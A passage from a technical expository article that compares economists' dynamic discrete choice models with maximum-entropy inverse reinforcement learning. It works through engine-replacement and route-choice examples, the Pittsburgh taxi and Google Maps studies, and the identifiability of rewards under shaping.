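where q(g) is the total probability of the nest containing a. When every ζ is 1, this is Shannon entropy. As ζ approaches 0, only the choice between nests contributes.

This model suits an owner who can buy the same engine from two suppliers, because full service bays affect both offers. Putting the two offers in one nest and the option of keeping the current engine in another gives these results.

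| Offers | ζ | Correlation of the offers' shocks | Replace a good engine | Replace a worn engine | V(worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0 | 31% | 55% | −1.98 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 48% | −3.46 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.99 | 21% | 42% | −4.50 |
| One | – | – | 20% | 41% | −4.74 |

In the worn state at ζ = 0.5, keeping the engine is worth −4.11 and each offer is worth −4.54. Together the two offers are worth −4.54 + 0.5 log 2, or about −4.19. An ordinary logit choice between −4.11 and −4.19 gives a 52 per cent chance of keeping the engine, and the two offers split the other 48 per cent equally. These probabilities have a Shannon entropy of 1.03 but a nested bonus of 0.86. The bonus is smaller because the suppliers' shocks usually rise and fall together, so the owner gains less from choosing between them.

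An analyst who ignored the correlation and used the ordinary logit would infer that keeping the engine is worth log(0.52/0.24), or 0.77, more than buying from one supplier. The true gap is 0.43. To recover it, the analyst replaces the log-probability of each offer with ζ log q(a) + (1 − ζ) log q(g). The analyst can't determine ζ from these frequencies alone, since any ζ fits them with suitable Q-values. If one supplier raises its price, however, the analyst can learn about ζ from the share of its customers who switch to the other supplier instead of keeping their old engines. Transport researchers use a nested model for the similar problem of overlapping roads.

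### A bonus that can rule actions out

Suppose there are two actions and the agent maximises

q(1)Q(1) + q(2)Q(2) − ½ [ q(1)² + q(2)² ]

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, gives

q(1) = ½ + ½ [ Q(1) − Q(2) ]

If this is below 0 or above 1, the agent uses the nearer of those limits. The same rule follows if the difference between the two shocks is uniform between −1 and 1. The agent then chooses action 1 when action 1's shock exceeds action 2's by more than Q(2) − Q(1), which happens with the probability above. For mean-zero shocks, the matching bonus is q(1)q(2), which is the quadratic term plus ½.

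When the gap in values is 1 or more, the worse action has probability zero. In the engine example, V(good) ≈ −7.68 and V(worn) ≈ −8.53. The owner replaces 38 per cent of worn engines but never replaces a good one, because keeping a good engine is worth 1.23 more than replacing it and the shocks can make up a difference of at most 1. Multiplying the quadratic term by a constant c makes the shock difference range from −c to c, so a large enough c would make replacing a good engine possible again.

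These zeros can be realistic, since nobody considers every possible action, but they make inference harder. A single entry reading "good, replaced" would make the probability of the whole log zero under this model with these rewards, which is a milder form of the problem that led Rust to add shocks. An analyst whose log has no such entries can infer only that the gap is at least 1, not that it is 1.23. *Duality in dynamic discrete choice models* (2021) covers such cases by mapping each set of choice probabilities to a set of possible payoff vectors instead of a single one.

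### Bonuses that no shocks can produce

With two actions, any smooth bonus that keeps both probabilities positive corresponds to some distribution of shocks. The probability of action 1 rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its advantage grows, so it is the cumulative distribution function of some difference between the two actions' shocks. This argument does not extend to more than two actions.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's counterexample is the bonus Σ log q(a), which no distribution of shocks can reproduce when there are four or more actions. The agent's first-order condition is Q(a) + 1/q(a) = η, so

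q(a) = 1/(η − Q(a))

with η set so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose actions A, B and C are worth 0 each and D is worth 8.57. Then η is 10, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Raising B's value slightly lowers A's probability at a rate of 0.000192 per unit. If C's value is 6 instead of 0, the rate is 0.000220.

Hidden shocks cannot produce this increase. A tiny rise in B's value switches a month's choice from A to B only if A and B were virtually tied for the highest total. Raising C's value can put C ahead of both in some of those months, but it cannot create new ties between A and B, so the rate of switching can only fall or stay the same. Hofbauer and Sandholm list all such conditions on how choice probabilities respond to payoffs. Choices that come from a smooth bonus must satisfy only some of them, including symmetry, which requires that a small rise in B's value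 lower A's probability as fast as a small rise in A's value lowers B's. An experimenter who varied payoffs could therefore test both theories together by checking symmetry, and test hidden shocks alone by checking whether raising C's value ever increases the rate of switching from A to B.

With three actions, the logarithmic bonus meets all the conditions, but other bonuses do not. Mai and Jaillet use a 2017 result by Feng, Li and Wang to show that regularised decision processes are strictly more general than those with additive shocks when there are at least three actions.

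They restore the equivalence by replacing the fixed shock distribution with a set of distributions. In each state, the agent gets whichever distribution is most favourable given the current values. Every regularised decision process corresponds to a model of this kind, and vice versa. For instance, if the set contains all mean-zero shocks with standard deviation s, the bonus is s Σ √(q(a)(1 − q(a))). For two equally good actions, this equals s, because in the most favourable case one shock is +s whenever the other is −s, and the agent always picks the positive one. Gumbel shocks with σ = 1 have a standard deviation of 1.28, but independent draws give the agent a bonus of only 0.69, compared with 1.28 in the most favourable case.

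Another of Mai and Jaillet's formulas shows that even the softmax rule does not require Gumbel shocks in this wider class. If each shock is exponential with mean one and the dependence between shocks is as favourable as possible, the bonus is 1 + H(q), which is Shannon entropy plus a constant. But this dependence is hard to interpret for a real engine owner. It has to change whenever the Q-values change, and there is no reason to expect full service bays and other hidden costs to vary together in the way that most favours the owner.

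### What economists gained

Economists needed a way to infer Q-values from choice frequencies when W has no formula. Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2016), in *Duality in dynamic discrete-choice models*, showed that this is a mass transport problem, the kind that arises in shipping goods from many sources to many destinations at the lowest cost. The analyst draws a large sample of shocks from the assumed distribution and assigns each draw to an action. The share of draws assigned to each action must match its frequency in the log, and the average shock received must be as large as possible. That largest average is −W*(q). The solution also gives the Q-values, up to a common constant, as the amounts to add to the actions' shocks so that each draw favours its assigned action. The assignment is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

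With two actions, the analyst only needs to rank the draws by how much the shock to replacement exceeds the shock to keeping. Owners replace 40.9 per cent of worn engines, so the analyst assigns the top 40.9 per cent of draws to replacement. The cut-off is the amount by which keeping is worth more than replacing, which is 0.37 with Gumbel shocks and 0.42 with normal shocks of the same variance.

How much the shape of the shock distribution matters depends on the question. Suppose an analyst assumes that keeping a good engine costs nothing and that replacement costs the same in both states. Normal shocks then give estimated costs of about 1.1 for running a worn engine and 2.2 for replacement, compared with 1 and 2 in the Gumbel model, so the ratio barely changes. If the price of replacement then rose by half, both models would predict that owners replace 22.5 per cent of worn engines. For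 good engines, the forecasts would be 8.8 per cent with normal shocks and 9.6 per cent with Gumbel shocks. The correlation between shocks matters much more than the shape of their distribution in this example. When a second supplier enters, the forecast for worn engines ranges from 41 to 55 per cent depending on the correlation.

In an earlier working paper, *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models Via Convex Analysis*, Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2013) proposed a two-step estimator that allows shocks to be correlated with each other and with the state. They reported good results in simulations and applied the estimator to Rust's bus data. The analyst has to specify the shock distribution before drawing the sample, so the method does not show which distribution is right.

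### What machine learning gained

Machine learning researchers started from the bonus. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) gave a general treatment of decision processes with a concave bonus, and Jeon and colleagues (2021) studied the inverse problem for that framework. According to Mai and Jaillet, other researchers had already added Tsallis entropy, a family that includes the quadratic bonus, to obtain random policies that give some actions zero probability. The shock model suggests that such a policy could describe a person when hidden payoffs have a limited range.

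Another common regulariser penalises a machine's new policy for moving away from its old one during training. The penalty is σ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_old(a)). Expanding the logarithm splits it into the usual entropy bonus and an extra reward of σ log π_old(a) for each action. The machine therefore behaves like an agent with Gumbel shocks who prefers actions that were more likely under the old policy.

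Mai and Jaillet also show that, for any given reward function, the policy a bonus produces is optimal for an agent who receives no bonus but is constrained to keep a certain amount of randomness in each state. The match holds only for that reward function, so it can fail when a counterfactual changes the rewards. For example, requiring an entropy of at least 0.676 in the worn state reproduces the owner's 41 per cent replacement rate. If the replacement cost then rises from 2 to 3, the logit model predicts a rate of 22 per cent, but the constrained owner still replaces at 41 per cent, the lowest rate the constraint allows. To be useful for prediction, a correspondence must hold for all rewards, as the one between shocks and their matching bonus does.

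### What is special about the Gumbel case

Kang (2026) and Rawat and Rust (2026) present the correspondence in its Gumbel form, although the general theorem is older than both works. But Gumbel shocks have properties that other shocks lack, besides giving convenient formulas.

Some choice rules give each action a weight that depends only on its own value, and the probability of each action is proportional to its weight. Such rules are attractive because the analyst can calculate each weight separately. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the logit is the only rule of this kind that either additive shocks or a smooth bonus can produce.

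The other property concerns estimation. An analyst can maximise any of these bonuses subject to matching the feature averages, and the multipliers on the constraints will again be reward weights. But the link between feature matching and maximum likelihood depends on the logarithm in the softmax rule. With the quadratic bonus, matching features is a form of least squares instead.

To see this, suppose that each owner makes a single choice between two actions and that the gap in their values is θf, where f is a known feature of the engine. Let y equal 1 if the owner takes action 1 and 0 otherwise, and let p = ½ + ½θf be the predicted probability. As long as every p lies strictly between 0 and 1, matching the feature average means choosing θ so that

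Σ f (y − p) = 0

where the sum runs over owners. This is also the condition for minimising the sum of (y − p)². Maximum likelihood instead divides each term by p(1 − p), which gives more weight to owners whose choices the model predicts with near certainty. For a general choice rule, each term in the likelihood condition also includes the slope of p with respect to the gap in values. The two methods therefore agree for every data set only if that slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is true of the logistic curve and no other.

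## How do the two approaches compare in route choice?

Route choice is the clearest case of both fields modelling the same behaviour. Machine-learning researchers published a model of drivers' routes in 2008, and transport economists published theirs in 2013. Under the same assumptions, each route has the same probability in both models. The fields differ in how they compute the model, what they include in the reward and how they measure success. Researchers in the two fields have also made opposite complaints about how such models treat routes that share a road.

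A route model needs some randomness because drivers often do not take the fastest route. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite research in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 trips by 102 drivers followed the route that a commercial planner rated fastest. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No more than eight students favoured any one route, and 15 changed their choice with conditions such as rush hour or snow.

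### From whole routes to single roads

An analyst can apply the ordinary logit model to route choice by treating each complete route as one option. But a city has far too many routes to list, and nobody records which ones a driver considered. Analysts have therefore generated a set of plausible routes and fitted the model to that set. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, warn that adding or removing a few routes can change the estimates significantly. Correcting for how the analyst sampled the routes solves this problem for estimation. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, report that how to apply such a correction when predicting routes is still an open problem.

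The recursive logit model does not need a list of candidate routes. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, treat a trip as a sequence of choices between road links, the stretches of road between junctions. The state is the link the driver is on, and the action is the next link. Turning from link k onto link a brings a reward r(k,a), which is negative because travel takes time and money. Transitions are certain, since a driver who picks a link ends up on it. The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and the value is zero. There is no discounting, so a minute at the end of the trip counts as much as a minute at the start.

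With β = 1 and certain transitions, the soft Bellman equation becomes

V(k) = σ log Σ exp( [ r(k,a) + V(a) ]/σ )

where the sum runs over the links that the driver can take next. Writing z(k) for exp(V(k)/σ) and taking exponentials gives

z(k) = Σ exp(r(k,a)/σ) z(a), with z = 1 at the destination

These equations are linear in z, so standard software can solve them directly. If β were below 1, the last factor would be z(a)^β and the system would be nonlinear.

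The idea came from traffic assignment, which calculates the flow on each road from known travel costs. Zimmermann and Frejinger trace it to Dial's 1971 algorithm and list Akamatsu's 1996 article on cyclic flows among the later recursive formulations. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom addressed the inverse problem, estimating drivers' costs from their routes in a network with more than 7,000 links. They cite Akamatsu and Rust but none of the IRL papers, and Zimmermann and Frejinger describe the two route models as independent and parallel work.

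### When driving in circles pays

The earlier proof that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution assumed β < 1. Without discounting (β = 1), the equation may have no valid solution, even if every link has negative utility.

Suppose that a driver at a junction can reach the destination at a cost of 3, or take either of two loops that lead back to the same junction at a cost of c. With σ = 1, the equation for the junction is

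z = exp(−3) + 2 exp(−c) z

If c = 5, the driver takes a loop on only 1.3 per cent of visits to the junction. If c = 1, the driver takes one on 74 per cent of visits and makes 2.8 laps on average before leaving. If c = 0.5, solving the equation gives z ≈ −0.23. A computer would return this number without an error, but a negative number has no real logarithm, so the junction has no value and the model gives no choice probabilities.

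The reason is that the driver receives new hidden shocks at every visit, and the better of two mean-zero Gumbel shocks averages log 2, or about 0.69. If the cost of a lap, c, is less than that, a driver who keeps taking the better loop gains on average from every lap and has no reason to stop. The same threshold comes from counting routes. There are 2ⁿ routes with n laps, each with a weight proportional to exp(−cn), so the total weight is finite only if c is greater than log 2.

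For a whole network, the analyst puts the terms exp(r(k,a)/σ) for all links except the destination into a matrix. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) proves that the model works if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 and fails if it is above 1. A simple test is to check whether every row sums to less than 1, which guarantees that the largest eigenvalue is also below 1. A network can fail this test and still be valid.

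The problem mainly affects estimation. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that the best-fitting weights must be valid if every observed trip reaches its destination, but the search for those weights can still pass through invalid ones. Barnes and colleagues saw large jumps in their error measure when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them through the starting values, step sizes and stopping rule. The fitted model may give loops little weight in real networks, as Mai and colleagues report for the 2013 data, where routes with loops had very small probabilities.

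### The same probability for every route

The probability of a turn from k onto a is exp( [ r(k,a) + V(a) − V(k) ]/σ ). Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every value except the first, which leaves

P(route) = exp(total reward of the route/σ) / z(origin)

Here z(origin) is the sum of exp(total reward/σ) over all routes to the destination, including those with loops. A driver who chooses one road at a time therefore behaves like someone making a single logit choice among infinitely many routes.

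Ziebart and colleagues had derived the same formula in 2008 by maximising the entropy of routes subject to matching the features of observed routes. They later distinguished trajectory entropy from causal entropy, but the distinction makes no difference here because the driver's choice of link determines the next state. Without discounting, the estimators in both fields weight every period equally, so maximum likelihood and feature matching give identical estimates.

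To compute z, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom solved the linear system, while Ziebart's team used repeated substitution and stopped after a fixed number of passes. Each pass adds routes that are one link longer. In the junction example with c = 1, ten passes would miss about 5 per cent of the total. For the taxi study described below, Ziebart's team also limited training to a fixed set of reasonably good routes, which saved time and excluded most loops. This reintroduced the restricted set of options that the recursive logit model was designed to avoid.

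### Three routes of equal cost

A small network illustrates the two fields' complaints about overlapping routes. A driver can turn left onto a road that leads to the destination at a cost of 3, or turn right onto a road that costs 1 and leads to a fork, where two branches each lead to the destination at a further cost of 2. All three routes cost 3 in total.

With σ = 1, the recursive logit model gives z = 2 exp(−2) ≈ 0.271 at the fork and z = exp(−3) + exp(−1) × 0.271 ≈ 0.149 at the origin. Each of the three routes has probability exp(−3)/0.149, which is one third. The driver turns right two thirds of the time because the choice between two routes at the fork adds log 2 to the value of that turn.

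Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL applies the softmax rule to ordinary shortest-path values. Both turns then have a value of −3, so the driver takes each half the time, and does the same with the two branches at the fork. The left route therefore has a probability of one half, and the other two have one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues criticised this result because routes with equal rewards have different probabilities. The probabilities also change on the return trip, when the driver would take each route one third of the time because all three separate at the destination.

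Transport researchers make the opposite complaint. Suppose that the two right-hand routes share almost all their length and separate just before the destination. Drivers would probably regard them as one route with two endings, and Mai and colleagues would then expect half the drivers to go left and half to go right. As in Debreu's objection to logit, the recursive logit model still assigns one third of drivers to each route.

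The shortest-path softmax gives the split that transport researchers expect, but that split depends on where the routes divide, not on how much road they share. If the right-hand routes shared only their first few metres, drivers would have three nearly separate routes, and the rule would still give the left route a probability of one half.

Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom added a feature called link size to correct the rewards of overlapping routes. Mai and colleagues point out that the model still has logit's proportional substitution unless the analyst recalculates link size whenever travel conditions change. Their alternative, the nested recursive logit model, lets the scale of the shocks differ between links. If the hidden reasons for choosing between the two branches are minor, the shocks at the fork should be small. With a scale of s at the fork, turning right is worth −3 + s log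 2, which gives these probabilities.

| Model | Left route | Each right-hand route |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 33% | 33% |
| Nested, s = 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| Nested, s = 0.1 | 48% | 26% |
| Softmax on shortest-path values | 50% | 25% |

The last two rows look similar, but the two models respond differently to a change in cost. If the cost of one branch rose by 0.5, the nested model with s = 0.1 would put 99 per cent of the drivers at the fork on the other branch, while the shortest-path softmax would put 62 per cent there.

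The treatment of overlap matters most for predicting the effect of a road closure. If one of the right-hand branches closes, both the recursive logit and the nested model predict that drivers will split evenly between the two remaining routes. But in the recursive logit model, half of the displaced drivers switch to the left route, while in the nested model with s = 0.1, only about 7 per cent do, and the rest take the other right-hand branch. In a larger example from Mai and colleagues, with two groups of three routes, closing the most popular route raises the probability of the other two routes in its group by 151 per cent and that of the routes in the other group by 93 per cent.

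On real data, the nested model fitted significantly better than recursive logit and predicted better in cross-validation, which tests a model on trips it was not fitted to. However, it takes longer to estimate, because when scales differ, the equations for z are no longer linear and the values no longer cancel along a route. Zimmermann and Frejinger list a study of cyclists' routes in a network of 42,384 links, where estimation took one hour for recursive logit and 336 hours for the nested model. They caution that such times also depend on the software and hardware.

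### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The network had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns between segments. After removing trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, they trained the model on a fifth of the remainder and tested it on 7,403 trips. For each test trip, they gave the model the start and destination and compared its most likely route with the driver's.

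| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax on shortest-path values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Lowest-cost route with that model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The study's headline figure of nearly 80 per cent is the average share of a trip's distance that the entropy model predicted correctly. Its predicted route closely matched the actual one on only 53 per cent of trips. Simply predicting the fastest route already matched 72 per cent of the distance, and the entropy model beat the best alternative by about one percentage point.

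The entropy model's advantage was larger in the probabilities it assigned to the routes drivers actually took. The average log-probability was −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the shortest-path softmax, so a typical observed route was about 2.9 times as probable under the entropy model. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because the entropy model may have spread its probability over only the restricted set of good routes used in training, which would have given each of those routes a larger share.

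The team also converted the estimated weights into seconds and found that each extra road segment was equivalent to 1.4 seconds of added travel time, apart from the effect of its other features. Economists make a similar conversion when they estimate the value of travel time. But the study compared the entropy model only with other machine-learning methods and the fastest route, not with the route models that transport economists used at the time.

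### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied IRL to a network with about 200 million states. They used trips from two weeks of Google Maps navigation, with 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. The existing method chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

The team reported that route quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent at a global scale, and Rawat and Rust repeat that range, but only the 16 per cent figure comes from worldwide data. It is the relative gain for car trips, where the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the driver's route rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent with the new method. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where exact matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent. That test covered only selected cities because there were no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

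The choice between soft and ordinary values also made little difference for this purpose in the study. The table gives the share of exact matches for car trips in nine test cities, where the old method matched 42.7 per cent of trips exactly.

| Reward | Softmax on shortest-path values | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| With a separate adjustment for every road segment | 49.0% | 49.2% |
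| With those adjustments and a neural network | 49.9% | 50.1% |

In the table, using a richer reward adds nearly five percentage points, while changing the model adds at most 0.2. One reason the models differ so little is that the service recommends only the route with the highest estimated reward. The softmax formula affects the estimated weights but isn't used to choose the final route. In the three-route network, both models would rate the routes as equally good, although they disagree about how often drivers take each one. Even in the log-probabilities, the entropy model had no consistent advantage. With the richest reward, it did better for cars and worse for two-wheelers.

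The final system used a compromise that Barnes and colleagues call receding horizon inverse planning. It applies the soft Bellman equation to the next H links and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. With H = 1 it is the shortest-path softmax, and with unlimited H it is maximum entropy IRL. In the three-route network, a horizon of two links is enough to give each route a probability of one third. A horizon of ten gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL. It was only about 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method. The team described this gain as statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

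Most of the model's 360 million parameters are adjustments for single road segments, and some of these correct the map instead of measuring a preference. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed, so the road received a large penalty. Drivers used it anyway, and the model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the penalty. Such adjustments improve recommendations on existing roads. But a planner predicting traffic on a proposed road would have no adjustment for it, and could not tell how much of the adjustments on nearby roads reflects drivers' preferences.

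### Comparing the fields on the same trips

Researchers have seldom run the two fields' methods on the same trips. Kristensen tried to do so in a 2021 thesis, *On inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice for predicting path choices*, using cyclists' routes in a network of 42,000 links. Kristensen obtained results for two econometric models but not for the two IRL models, mainly because the adapted code was numerically unstable. The thesis therefore does not show which approach predicts better. If recursive logit and maximum entropy IRL use the same features and consider all routes, they are the same model, so comparing them would test only the software.

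Comparisons are more informative when the rewards differ. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), Zhao and Liang propose using a neural network to represent a reward that depends on the trip's context. Earlier versions of both recursive logit and maximum entropy IRL assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features. A neural network can capture more complicated preferences, but its weights cannot be read as the penalty for each turn or minute. One remedy is policy distillation, which fits a simpler, more readable model to the network's predicted choices. According to Tran, Bui and Mai in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), Liang and colleagues used this technique on travel-survey data from Singapore, though to model people's daily activities rather than their routes.

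Tran, Bui and Mai also review a newer approach to overlapping routes, called perturbed utility route choice. It assigns a flow to every link instead of a probability to every route, and a penalty prevents all the traffic from using the best route. Routes that share a link also share its flow variable, so the model accounts for the overlap without a scale for each link. The model suits planners who need the total traffic on each link. But many combinations of routes can produce the same flows, so the result may not show which routes individual drivers took.

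The same review, whose search ran to August 2026, found that evidence remains limited on how well learned models predict the response to real interventions or transfer to other networks. Predicting ordinary trips well does not show that a model can do either. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike the price, have a child to drop off at school, not know about the road, or be avoiding congestion. Tran and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible reward can fit the observed routes equally well under any of these explanations. Because the explanations imply different responses to a lower toll, records from before and after a toll change would be a stronger test than more trips at the old price.

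## What can choices reveal about rewards?

An analyst who knows an engine owner's exact choice probabilities, the transition law and the discount factor still cannot work out the owner's costs. The engine example has four rewards, one for each combination of state and action, but only two independent choice probabilities. These are the probability of replacing a good engine and the probability of replacing a worn one, and the probabilities of keeping each engine follow by subtraction. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards and n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n degrees of freedom in the rewards remain undetermined, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out.

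Different values of those free numbers can completely change what the owner appears to dislike. With β = 0.9 and σ = 1, the owner replaces 20 per cent of good engines and 41 per cent of worn ones under either column of rewards below.

| State | Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | 0 | −0.9 |
| Good | Replace | −2 | −2 |
| Worn | Keep | −1 | −0.9 |
| Worn | Replace | −2 | −1 |

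Under the original rewards, a worn engine costs more to run. Under the alternative, wear doesn't affect running costs, but replacing a worn engine is cheaper, as if a subsidy covered half the price.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

The two columns differ by reward shaping, which adds the following term to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state:

Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

In the table, Φ is 0 for a good engine and 1 for a worn one. Shaping adds Φ(s) to the reward in the current state and subtracts the discounted expected Φ of the next state. On average, the Φ added in the next state cancels the amount subtracted, after discounting. Over an infinite horizon, shaping therefore changes the expected total reward only by Φ of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

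For a given transition law, a given σ and a given β below 1, two rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by shaping. To prove the "if" part, let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward r, and add Φ(s) to every Q(s,a). The log-sum-exp in each state rises by Φ(s), so with the shaped reward the right-hand side of the equation becomes

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) [ V(s′) + Φ(s′) ] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

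The raised values therefore solve the new equation, which has only one solution. The values of all actions in a state have risen by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same.

For the "only if" part, the softmax rule gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

A second reward that produces the same policy satisfies the same formula with its own values, V₂. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels log π and leaves a shaping term with Φ = V₂ − V.

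If Φ equals c/(1 − β) in every state, shaping adds c to every reward. An analyst cannot identify c from any record of choices in an infinite-horizon problem, and so can at best recover rewards up to a constant.

### Who proved which part

In machine learning, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policies of an agent without shocks or an entropy bonus. For such an agent, two sets of rewards can also have the same optimal policy without being related by shaping. In the engine example without shocks, never replacing is optimal whether a replacement costs 2 or 3, but no Φ turns one set of rewards into the other. The reward for keeping a worn engine is the same in both sets, so Φ(worn) = 0. The reward for keeping a good engine is also the same, so Φ(good) = 0, and shaping therefore can't change the replacement cost. Under the softmax rule, the agent would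 replace engines less often at the higher cost. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved the full result for entropy-regularised agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*: for every function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function.

Economists established essentially the same result much earlier. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) credit Rust's 1994 work with showing that choices alone do not identify the discount factor. They credit Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the broader result that for any discount factor, any known distribution of shocks, and any assumed reward for one reference action in each state, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions reproduces the observed choices. Assuming a reward for the reference action in each of n states is another way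 to set the n free numbers, so with Gumbel shocks and a given β, varying these assumed rewards generates the same family of rewards as shaping. Economists usually set the reference reward to zero, which can lead to wrong counterfactuals.

### The policy's own logarithm as a reward

Setting V to zero everywhere in the formula for r gives the simplest member of the family, r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s). This reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. With σ = 1, each exp(r) is a choice probability. The probabilities in each state add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so every state has a value of zero, as assumed.

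For the engine, this reward is −0.23 for keeping a good engine, −1.60 for replacing it, −0.53 for keeping a worn engine and −0.89 for replacing it. These values make little sense as costs, because installing the same engine costs nearly twice as much when the old one is good. They differ because log π already includes each choice's effect on future rewards. Keeping a good engine carries a penalty of 0.23 because the engine will be worn next month, although the owner pays nothing this month.

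The error matters when the future changes. If the owner were about to scrap the bus and cared only about the current month, under the true costs they would replace 12 per cent of good engines and 27 per cent of worn ones. An analyst who mistook log π for the reward would still predict 20 and 41 per cent.

Some questions have the same answer whichever reward in the family is the true one. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using log π as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided the transition law and discount factor stay the same, and they build estimators on this result. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the change cancels when two policies are compared. For example, if the engine starts out worn and the shocks are left out, never replacing it is worth 0.97 more than the owner's policy under the true costs. With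 log π as the reward, never replacing it is worth −5.26 and the owner's policy −6.23, which is also a difference of 0.97.

### Watching the same preferences in a second environment

Shaping terms depend on the discount factor β and the transition law, so changing either can make rewards that predicted the same choices predict different ones. Suppose a second owner has the same costs as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. The original rewards imply that this owner replaces 16 per cent of good engines and 35 per cent of worn ones, while the alternative rewards imply 22 and 44 per cent.

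For a wrong reward to survive both sets of data, it must differ from the true one by shaping in each environment, and the two shaping terms must coincide:

Φ(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) = Ψ(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) Ψ(s′)

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in this form. Cao and colleagues prove that if the equation can hold only when Φ or Ψ is constant, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. The engine meets this condition with two discount factors. Comparing the equations for a good and a worn engine shows that Φ and Ψ must change by the same amount between the states. Comparing those for keeping and replacing shows that β₁ times the change in Φ must equal β₂ times the change in Ψ. Because β₁ and β₂ differ, both changes must be zero, so Φ and Ψ are constant.

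The condition is awkward to check in larger problems. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent rank test. The two experts' policies give nk linear equations in 2n unknown state values, and the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1. The test also works for three or more experts. A change in the transition law can also make the reward recoverable up to a constant. For the engine, it would be enough to observe the owner again after a better oil let half of the good engines last another month.

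No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state. A bonus that the owner receives on every rainy day, whatever he or she does, cannot influence any decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward remains unidentified even if the experts face different weather. This gap does not affect predictions of behaviour as long as nobody can control the weather. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which data from two experts are enough to predict behaviour in a third environment without identifying the reward.

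Limited data make the estimated policies inexact, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in them can become large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly alike. Suppose the analyst overestimates by one percentage point how often the first owner replaces good engines. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the estimated difference in cost between replacing a good engine and replacing a worn one is off by 0.1 to 0.3, depending on which equations the analyst uses. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the error is at least 4, twice the true cost of a replacement. Rolland and colleagues add that estimation error in the transition law can make the rank test misleading.

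These results rely on the softmax rule, whereas a perfect optimiser's choices reveal only which action is best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) addresses this harder case by letting the researcher choose the environments. If the researcher can design them freely, the number of environments needed to estimate a reward on d states to within ε of the truth grows only with log(d/ε).

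All of this assumes that the experts have the same reward. Two owners with different discount factors may well have different costs too, and the analyst must know both discount factors beforehand. The assumption of a shared reward is easier to defend when the analyst observes one owner before and after a change in how engines wear.

### Restricting the reward instead

An analyst with one environment can rule out shaping by making assumptions about the reward. If keeping a good engine costs nothing and replacement costs the same in both states, only a zero shaping term preserves both properties. The feature-matching search described earlier could therefore end at exactly −1 and −2.

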